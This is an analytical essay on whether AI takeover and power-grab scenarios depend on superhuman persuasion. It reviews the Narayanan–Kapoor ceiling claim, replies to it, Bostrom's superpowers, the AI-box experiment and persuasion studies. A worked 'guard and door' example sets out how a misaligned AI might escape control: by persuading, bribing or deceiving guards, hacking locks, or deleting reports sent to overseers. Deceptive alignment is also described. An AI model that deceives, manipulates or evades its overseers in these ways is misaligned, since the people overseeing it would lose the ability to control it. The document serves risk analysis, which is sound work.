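# How much AI takeover and power-concentration scenarios depend on superhuman persuasion

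## The claim that humans are near the limit, and how to test what depends on it

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future, suddenly or gradually, against the wishes of the people who built and use them. In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize control of one or more states by illegitimate means. Researchers have argued about both for years, and several have written detailed accounts of how they might happen, sometimes month by month.

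Takeover scenarios usually begin with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. It may act as its developers wish for as long as they can correct it and pursue its own goals afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Many scenarios also include a fast takeoff, in which AI systems take over the work of AI research, improve their own successors, and go from roughly human level to far above it within months or a few years. Developers can defend against takeover through alignment, which means giving the AI the right goals, and through control, which means limiting what it can do even if its goals are wrong. Control can include monitoring the AI, restricting its access and keeping the means to shut it down.

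Controlling an AI depends on people who read alerts, grant permissions and decide whether to shut it down, so an AI that could persuade these people could get past most safeguards. Partly for this reason, the AI in takeover scenarios is often extraordinarily persuasive and able to plan around its opponents. If humans are already near the limit of both abilities, scenarios that rely on them are less plausible. People on both sides of the debate have spent much less time on how many scenarios rely on these abilities than on whether humans are near the limit.

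### A ceiling on forecasting and persuasion

The best-known argument for such a limit comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, with people and organisations in control throughout. They reject fast takeoff and think that "superintelligence", as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Human power has grown enormously, with little change in human biology, because people kept acquiring better tools. They therefore think an AI's abilities should be compared with those of people who also have computers and AI.

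Even with a chess program's help, a player can hardly do better than copy the program's moves, because chess rewards fast calculation over long sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks resemble chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck for a World Bank talk, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational ones (chess), intrinsic ones (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). More computing power directly relieves computational limits. It helps much less when progress requires an experiment nobody has run, or when a task leaves little room for anyone to improve.

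For many tasks of this last sort the two authors posit a high "irreducible error", an error that remains however able the performer is, because the outcome is partly random. Forecasting lets one put numbers on the idea. Forecasters often grade themselves by the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability they stated and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so that a lower score is better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate wins with probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected score is

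*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second term on the right is the forecaster's error, which skill can reduce to zero, but skill can't reduce the first term. In a race where *p* is 0.6, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.24, and someone who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25. If most political questions are like that race, good human teams already score close to the best possible, and even an unlimited intellect would do only slightly better.

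Narayanan and Kapoor think humans are already near the limit of performance in two areas. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Together, these predictions are the ceiling claim. For persuasion, they offer nothing like the formula above, and it is harder to say what the random part would be. Presumably, whether someone gives in depends largely on interests, loyalties and moods that no choice of words can change.

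The claim compares AI with trained people, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools", so an AI that beats an average voter or a lone canvasser does not refute it. The condition about self-interest narrows the claim further, and the authors think others often overlook it. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured how well language models persuade. In some of its tests, subjects only reported, after a chat, whether they believed a statement. In others, they stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people give to charity unprompted. Neither kind of test is much evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. More recently, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world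 championship debaters. How far this more impressive result counts against the ceiling claim also depends on what the persuaded people stood to lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction is not quite precise, because they do not know how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses that they regard as minor, such as poor calibration in forecasting (saying 90% about things that happen 70% of the time) and limited patience in persuasion. The allowance for patience could turn out to be large. A machine does not tire, so it might win someone over in the fortieth conversation when a human expert would have given up after the third. That result could be described as superhuman persuasion or as ordinary persuasion with more stamina. The second description is consistent with the claim that humans are near the limit, even though the person has still changed sides.

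### From the ceiling to control

The two authors write that people who presume superintelligence picture the control problem as building a "galaxy brain" and then keeping it in a box. They conclude that the problem becomes much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than humans who have AI assistance, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Superhuman persuasion here means persuading more effectively than the best human experts can on the same task.

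The word "especially" implies that persuasion plays a supporting part in the argument. The argument depends mostly on the broader premise about humans with AI assistance, and on a long list of ordinary engineering measures: audits before deployment, monitoring during it, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives a system or an employee only the access the job requires. But all these measures also depend on the limit on persuasion, because a person can waive each of them. For example, an auditor can sign off too early, or an administrator can grant an exception. If AI could obtain such waivers at will, the quality of the engineering would hardly matter.

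Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also exclude military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a considerable omission for takeover, because some scenarios end in the use of force.

### The reply from the other camp

The AI Futures Project answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which misaligned AI ends up in charge, and its members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They accept that some domains have an irreducible error but see no reason why it should lie at the human level.

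They first argue that there is no single human level of ability. Talent has a long tail, so the best performer in a village of a hundred people loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, and each has admirers who think no one could do better. Tools then raise the record further. The group says nobody can be sure whether the baseball player Mark McGwire had more talent than Ty Cobb, but McGwire on steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. Forecasting records have also been broken repeatedly. The group suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) by 2010, and at teams of superforecasters working without software by 2020. The group says less about persuasion, chiefly that someone who had seen only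 their native village could not have predicted Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs. Finally, they argue that evolution on the African savanna did not select for the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans had reached it.

The argument from talent weakens the claim, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, less than it first seems to, because a team that recruits from the whole world already includes the most talented people. A commenter who mostly sided with the reply pointed out that athletic records fall by smaller and smaller margins, as one would expect near a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the argument from tools as part of their own case. In a follow-up for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complained that the reply "mostly talks past us". They had never meant that irreducible error is fixed. Better polling improves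 forecasts (in the formula, more information moves *p* towards 0 or 1 and so shrinks the first term), and AI may well improve human forecasters' results along with the machines'. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, has a fairly simple computational structure, so trained people with modest software can get nearly as much accuracy as the available information allows.

This clarification makes the ceiling claim easier to defend but less reassuring, because it now compares AI with humans who have good AI tools and can trust them. The AI Futures Project doubts that humans could trust those tools. If the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned, its members write, "then there is no defense". An official who receives a persuasive message from a misaligned system may have only another copy of that system to check it with.

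Members of the AI Futures Project agree that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that it is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, say, energy generation. In a footnote, they allow that humans might be exactly at the limit, and say only that Narayanan and Kapoor have not provided much evidence either way. Scott Alexander, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as the reply's author, has since gone a little further. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), written when the best forecasting bots and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart, he called the ceiling claim a "great test case" and wrote that he had never found a decisive refutation of it. He reasons that if the bots stop improving once they match the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research.

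*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a reply published in the newsletter AGI Friday the same month, gives reason to doubt that last inference. The writer expects forecasting to have a low ceiling but thinks this is almost no evidence about other skills. Most things people want to predict are chaotic, like next month's weather, and a match between two top teams is close to a coin flip for any forecaster. The writer compares concluding from this that superintelligence will not amount to much to pointing out that no AI can become good at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure chance. However, the writer tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful test. The ceiling claim may well be true of only one of the two skills, so results from forecasting tournaments should not count for or against a scenario that needs superhuman persuasion.

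All of this concerns whether the ceiling exists. The reply has only one sentence, near its end, on whether the scenarios require that it doesn't. It says that even if true superintelligence is impossible, humanity will still face beings as capable as the brightest humans, "Einstein, Mozart, and Machiavelli all rolled into one", that run many times faster and can be mass-produced. The reply evidently takes the danger to remain even if there is a ceiling, but it does not show which parts of its own scenario would still hold.

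In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. The definition does not require AI to be more persuasive than top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI were built and deployed within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. They do not expect that to happen, and agreeing that the world would not be normal falls well short of agreeing that AI would take over. The two camps also agree that alignment remains unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about whether other control measures would be enough, since the *AI 2027* camp expects those measures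 to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### Superpowers and a box

The question of what a takeover requires is older than this exchange. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave it a systematic form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises the relevant chapter, in which Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control of the world:

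| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Building military force, surveillance, space transport |
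| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so out-arguing a champion debater would fall far short. His takeover story has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and acquires whatever superpowers it lacked. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it needs to. Fourth, it acts in the open. Social manipulation is most useful in the third phase, for the escape.

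But the table also lists hacking as a means of escape, and readers of the book soon noticed how far one superpower could substitute for another. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* argued that an AI that needed researchers to improve it could win them over by superhuman manipulation, or by "lots of funds plus human-comparable social manipulation", with the funds earned or stolen. The participant had identified, eleven years early, the central difficulty with the ceiling claim, which is that human-level persuasion backed by a large budget may be enough.

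A still older source, the AI-box experiment, isolates persuasion from everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devised it in 2002. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* traces it to people repeatedly asking him why an AI couldn't simply be kept isolated inside the computer. The standard answer was that "humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would persuade someone to let it out. The experiment let doubters test this. One person played the AI, another played the gatekeeper, and they talked over a text channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, promising the gatekeeper $10 the first time and $20 the second if he failed to get out. Both gatekeepers let him out, and he never revealed how he persuaded them.

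The rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards are more instructive than the outcomes. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper any real payment or make any real threat. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, and neither does getting them to accept an apparently harmless gift that a real AI could use to break loose. One gatekeeper has sole authority over the release. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might escape through a night janitor with a mobile phone, but he excludes that too. He allows only persuasion because he wanted to test the very strong claim that a mind far above ours could take over a human mind through a text terminal. Superpersuasion is a convenient name for this ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything, which goes far beyond beating the best human experts.

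The two games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results strictly anecdotal. The persuader was human, so if the games show anything about persuasion, it is that human skill is sometimes enough to get the box opened. They give no reason to think superhuman skill is needed. But each gatekeeper gave up only a few dollars and the satisfaction of winning, a sacrifice about the same size as the £20 bonus that Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed.

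### The removal test

A capability can play different roles in a scenario, and people often confuse these roles when they argue about persuasion. The capability is *necessary* if the scenario fails without it and nothing else in the scenario can replace it. It is *replaceable* if another capability the AI already has in the scenario would achieve the same result, perhaps with more difficulty. It only *speeds things up* if the same events would happen later without it. It is *irrelevant* if the AI has it but no event in the scenario depends on it. The ceiling claim, if true, directly rules out a scenario only when superhuman persuasion is necessary to it. But a delay can also prevent a scenario if humans would use the extra months to notice what is happening.

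To find out which case applies, one can rerun the scenario with the AI's persuasive ability held at the best human level and see which steps fail. This is called the removal test. The AI must be free to change its plan, since a capable schemer that knew it could not persuade the oversight committee would not rely on doing so. But it may use only the abilities that the scenario has already given it; otherwise a defender of the scenario could rescue any plot by adding a new ability. The test's name is slightly exaggerated, because the AI can still persuade as well as the best humans, and human-level persuasion is all that con artists, spy recruiters and coup leaders have ever had.

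The ceiling claim is again imprecise here, because "the best human level" can mean two things. The *skill cap* limits each conversation or forecast to the quality of a human expert's. The AI keeps its speed, its memory and its ability to run many copies, so it could hold a hundred thousand expert conversations at once and forget none of them. The stricter *total cap* limits the AI's whole influence, or its whole foresight, to what a well-equipped human team could achieve. Under either cap, the AI may still be superhuman in other fields, such as programming or weapons design.

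A scenario that passes under the total cap also passes under the skill cap, because the skill cap allows the AI everything the total cap does and more. But a scenario can pass under the skill cap and fail under the total cap. Suppose an AI wins an election by talking at length with every undecided voter in the country, no more skilfully than a good canvasser would. This plan passes under the skill cap but fails under the total cap, because no campaign has that many good canvassers. It depends on throughput, the amount of work an AI can do in a given time. Narayanan and Kapoor's text supports either cap. Their comparison with whole teams suggests the total cap. But they are also willing to make allowances for human impatience, which suggests that an AI might win by persistence without proving them wrong, and in that case only the skill cap holds. Anyone who cites the ceiling claim as a reason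 for calm needs the total cap, which is the stronger reading.

### One guard and one door

Yudkowsky's gatekeeper scenario makes a good worked example without his rules. In this version, a misaligned AI is trying to get a door opened. Several guards take turns on duty, each has a key, and the AI can talk to whichever guard is there.

The AI can try to *persuade* a guard who knows what is behind the door and knows that he will lose his job, or worse, if he opens it. The ceiling claim applies to this case. If the claim is right, the AI does about as well as a skilled human recruiter would, and usually fails.

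The AI can pay the guard. If the sum is large enough, the guard acts in his own interest as he sees it, and the claim that humans are near the limit of persuasion does not apply. The AI needs money and a way to deliver it, but it doesn't need to be more persuasive than anyone else offering a bribe.

*Deceiving* the guard is a borderline case. He receives what seems to be an order from his captain, in the captain's voice, and opens the door believing it is his duty. He has unknowingly acted against his own interest, and the essay does not settle whether this counts. It does discuss phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords, and there it relies on downstream defences such as mail filters and secure browsers. The equivalent here is a rule that the guard must ring the captain back.

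The AI can also wait, because a large enough group of guards may include one who already wants the door open, out of sympathy for the AI or a grudge against his employer. The AI needs a lot of patience, and some judgement of character to recognise him when he comes on duty, but very little persuasion. Waiting fails if the AI faces a deadline, for instance if its developers will replace it next month.

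It can also get in by exploiting a flaw in the lock's software, in which case neither the guard nor anything one could say to him matters.

In this small scenario, the AI can do without persuasion if it has money, forged voices, time or skill at hacking. If it has none of these, as under the rules of the AI-box experiment, it needs persuasion. Whether persuasion is necessary depends on what else the AI has, so no single answer covers "AI takeover" in general.

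Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to this. Bribery, forgery and faulty locks are old problems, and security engineers know to require two keys, watch the bank accounts and patch the lock. An irresistibly persuasive AI would be a new problem, but if no such AI can exist, people know how to handle the problems that remain. The AI Futures Project replies with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. Good passwords stop only the second kind. An AI far above human level in hacking and planning would belong with Mossad even if it argued no better than a barrister. The two sides therefore disagree about how good AI will become at everything other than persuasion, and their dispute no longer depends on whether persuasion has a ceiling.

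The two caps come apart when the AI asks many guards instead of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert human persuader has a 1% chance with any given guard, that the guards decide independently, and that a human team could approach 20 of them before time ran out, while the AI could approach 200. Suppose also that a single report to the captain ends the attempt. The chance that the door opens is then:

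| | No refusing guard reports the approach | One refusing guard in ten reports it |
|---|---|---|
| One guard, expert skill | 1% | 1% |
| 20 guards, expert skill (total cap) | 18% | 8% |
| 200 guards, expert skill (skill cap) | 87% | 9% |
| 200 guards, superhuman skill (50% per guard) | nearly 100% | 91% |

In the first column, the AI makes up for mediocre odds with each guard by trying many of them. It gets its door open without superhuman skill, and the choice of cap matters enormously. In the second column, the extra 180 guards barely improve its chances, because somebody raises the alarm long before the AI reaches most of them. Only superhuman skill gives it a good chance there. By reporting, the defenders have turned persuasive skill from replaceable to necessary, although the AI's other abilities are the same as before. This holds only as long as the reports get through. An AI that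 reads the captain's mail and can delete a warning before he sees it has the same chances as in the first column.

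## How far AI persuasion exceeds human persuasion, and why

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. It is the revised version of the study of canvassers and debaters mentioned earlier. The researchers, most of them at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered all four, publishing their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting the data.

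### A contest with experts

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and every effect was measured against that group.

The human experts had many advantages. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policies everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for the second experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, check which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written in their place.

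| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment only, while the other leads use the AI's pooled results from all three. Within the first experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, so its lead shrank by about two points after the coaching. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Of the individual human persuaders in the first two experiments, even the best had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to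 the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, to raise donations for the same charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more, a gap of 14.7 points. The paper's first version put the gap at 10.8 points, which is the figure Clark reported in June 2026 in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research.

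### What typing speed explains

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At the debater's pace, a 294-word reply would take more than eight minutes, over half the length of a typical conversation.

To test how much message length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment. They told it to write messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. People talked with the slowed AI for as many turns as with the fast one, so the fast AI's lead did not come simply from keeping people in the conversation for more turns.

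The paper's explanation for the fast AI's win is that it could fit more information into the conversation. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not detectably differ in persuasive effect. This part of the evidence is correlational, and it doesn't show why claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that moves a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were largely unable to tell accurate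 claims from inaccurate ones.

This AI beat experts when it could write as much as it liked, but not when its throughput was no greater than theirs. Speed evidently helps an AI within a single conversation, as well as letting it hold more of them. The skill cap, which holds each conversation at expert quality but leaves the AI its speed, therefore needs a more exact definition. If quality means how far a conversation moves the listener, the AI was already about four points above the cap. Defining quality as how well a persuader argues at a given pace is more useful for testing scenarios, because it separates skill from speed. By that definition, the AI was no better than a coached debater and stayed within the cap.

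The total cap, which compares the AI with a whole human team, is harder to defend. It may well hold for a single target. Five or six debaters typing at once could produce as many words as the AI, and they could also paste in prepared paragraphs, which the experiment's software did not allow. A determined organisation could put such a team on one important gatekeeper. But nobody could put one on every voter in a country, so the cap fails for a whole population even if no AI is more skilful than a debater.

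Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for humans' limited patience, but typing speed is a different limitation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that humans are slow but say that this rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Persuasion by text seems to be an exception, though a mundane one, because the debaters lacked time to type. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that they meant humans with "simple automated tools", such as a folder of prepared answers. Nobody has yet tested people with such a folder against an AI. If the tool is a language model that writes the replies, the human adds little, and the comparison is between two AIs.

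A company worried about an AI swaying its safety reviewers could easily limit the AI to a few short messages an hour. Judging by the results for the slowed AI, this would remove much of the advantage measured here, but it wouldn't protect people who talk to the AI outside the company's control.

It is less clear that any of this applies to behaviour. The donation experiment, where the AI's relative lead was largest, did not test a slowed-down AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two earlier experiments with 14,779 people. AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on actions. Conversations dense with information were best for changing opinions but less effective at producing political action. The AI may therefore have beaten the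 canvassers through something other than the density of its information, and limiting message length might not remove that advantage.

### How long it lasts and where it applies

Among participants who answered a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

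This decay matters less when the AI needs only a single decision, such as a reviewer's approval of a system, because the reviewer may change his mind only after approving it. A regime that needs public support for years would have to keep talking to people, and no one has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues list several other limits. All their conversations were in text, and humans may do better face to face, where rapport and standing count for more. Persuader and listener were strangers, so the AI's lead may not hold against friends, doctors or colleagues whom the listener already trusts. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might have done better than debaters and canvassers. Participants chose to take part and were paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes typing about policy with a stranger. An AI must also get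 past logins, identity checks and filters to reach its target. Several of these limits would matter less for an AI that already works with the person it is trying to persuade, because the two talk every day and the person has reason to rely on it.

### Persuading people against their own interest

People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, so only the donation experiment bears on the condition that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor, that the persuaded person acts against their own self-interest. Their objection to the earlier £20 charity test applies more strongly here, because the stake was a twentieth as large. However, the canvassers asked for the same small sum and did less than a third as well as the AI. If asking for pennies for children were too easy to reveal any skill, the AI and the canvassers should have done about equally well. The experiment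 is good evidence that AI can outperform professionals when little is at stake, but almost no evidence of what happens when a lot is.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human's, but it didn't lead them to give more. On average, they said they would give £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could be due to chance. People can therefore rate an adviser as highly convincing and still do what they would have done anyway. But the experiment is weak evidence about what a determined AI persuader could do, because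 nobody had told the AI to raise money. When asked to make the decision itself, the AI gave away the whole £97 every time, yet in conversation it suggested about £37 on average, much the same as the human advisers.

Other experiments have tested whether an AI can talk people into mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. An AI then argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI changed the minds of 42% of students, compared with 17% for a one-line hint that gave the wrong answer without an argument. Students were harder to persuade if they had been told after each of four earlier conversations that the AI was wrong. Only 21% of them gave in, compared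 with 48% of those who had not been told. Many gatekeepers lack this feedback, since an official who approves an AI's proposal may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

The students lost nothing by being wrong, but the quiz takers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) earned less when they were deceived. Schoenegger and colleagues paid them for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them, sometimes towards wrong ones. The AI was more persuasive than the paid humans. Still, a quiz taker who accepts a false answer believes it will earn him money, so he is like the guard who opens the door because he has heard his captain's voice. It is unclear whether the ceiling claim covers him.

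The same problem arises with fraud, where the losses are far larger. In romance-baiting scams, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online for weeks and then recommends a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of whom traffickers had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust by text. All 34 insiders asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and senior staff handled the final step, taking the victim's money, themselves.

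The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two new acquaintances, one a human and the other an AI posing as a human. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). This AI wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and waited minutes before sending them, so it can't have succeeded by overwhelming people with facts. Volunteers called it a good listener and sent it most of their messages. It seems to have succeeded through constant attention, which is close to the patience that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for.

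The result is interesting but tentative. The sample was tiny, and the human acquaintances were university staff with six hours of training, not professional fraudsters. The two apps differed, and installing one cost nothing. Actual scams are better evidence that people can be talked into ruin, and the people who run them have ordinary skill. These scammers need many targets, a false story and a willingness to drop anyone who seems doubtful.

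Google DeepMind has run the largest set of experiments on manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about policy, investments and food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that argued for one side. The AI was much more effective than the cards on investments, where people also staked more of a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. It was less effective on policy and least effective on supplements. The model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% otherwise, but the instruction often made no difference to what people did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

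These experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI manipulates better than people do. The researchers considered it indefensible to hurt participants, so they used invented funds and supplements that couldn't do anyone real harm. No ethics board would approve an experiment that would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, in which an AI tries to talk people into something dangerous, so the evidence will have to come from events outside the laboratory.

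Some such events have already happened. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida and a man in Belgium died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. In 2021, a man who had been confiding in a companion chatbot on the app Replika went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These acts were far more serious than anything seen in an experiment. But no one had instructed the chatbots to cause them, and it is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed, because these people were already in distress. Chatbots tend to agree with their users. In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, 87% of AI advisers endorsed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of human advisers. In these cases, the danger may have been that the chatbot went along with an idea when a friend would have objected. Because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, a few such tragedies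 are possible even if chatbots have very little power over the average person.

### The willing and the unwilling

Sceptics about extraordinary persuasion argue that hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work, and that salespeople, once modestly competent, succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Famous politicians, they say, usually rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, and hardly anyone has repeated the feat in a very different country or era. If people could become extraordinarily skilled at persuasion, someone should have shown it by now, as the best chess players do by beating almost everybody, year after year. The sceptics also expect a low ceiling on persuasive skill because skill matters most where the rules are clear and chance plays little part, whereas persuasion depends on moods and circumstances, and its targets can resist.

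The experiments count against the strongest version of this view. Nearly half of the people who opposed a policy came to support it after 15 minutes with an AI, and many of Jones and colleagues' students gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. None of them had been looking for a reason to change their minds. But they also had little reason to resist, and the sceptics could fairly say that people with no stake in a question are already partly willing to be persuaded.

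Even if the sceptics are right that persuaders succeed by finding the right people, an AI that can talk to millions will find more of them than any salesman. Workers in scam compounds already ask about a target's job, family and savings in the first few conversations, and managers use the answers to decide whether to continue. An AI could do the same with everyone who answers a message. This would help little if the AI needed the consent of a particular person, such as the head of a safety team, but it would help a great deal if any one of ten thousand employees would do.

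Some people expect AI to overcome even a particular person's resistance by reading everything that person has written and finding the argument that suits them. The evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and a much larger one in which tailoring helped only slightly.

### Three levels of persuasive ability

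The phrase "superhuman persuasion" covers abilities that differ enormously, and it helps to separate three levels.

At the lowest level, an AI is more persuasive than the best human experts, but only by enough to slightly improve its chances with any one person. There is strong evidence for this in text conversations between strangers about matters where the listener has little at stake. The advantage disappears when the AI has to write at human speed, at least when the aim is to change opinions.

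An AI with a large edge would succeed several times as often as an expert at persuading people to make large personal sacrifices. In the earlier example, it would win over half of the guards where a human wins over one in a hundred. The donation and romance experiments found ratios of about three to one, so an edge this large can't be dismissed. But those experiments involved only pennies and a free app, and the human comparison in the romance experiment was weak. There is no controlled evidence either way on whether AI is better than a skilled human at persuading people to knowingly make large sacrifices.

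No evidence supports superpersuasion, which would work on almost anyone. Clark used the word as a headline for the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, but in those experiments just over half of the people who initially opposed the policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. Making more claims would not close the gap. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the AI's effect by about four points, and the effect rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further tripling should add about four more. At that rate, moving the average listener by 50 points would take more than half a million claims in one conversation. Superpersuasion would therefore require some method not found in these experiments.

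## Forecasting and strategy, and how much foresight a seizure of power needs

The other half of the ceiling claim concerns foresight, but it covers only the forecasting of geopolitical events, such as elections. Anyone hoping to seize power would also want to predict how particular people will react, such as whether a colonel would obey an order to clear the square. They would also have to plan, which means choosing what to do based on what they expect. Discussions of takeover often call all of these strategy, but an AI could be no better than a superforecaster at predicting elections and still be much better at predicting what its own supervisor will do.

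### Where AI forecasting stands

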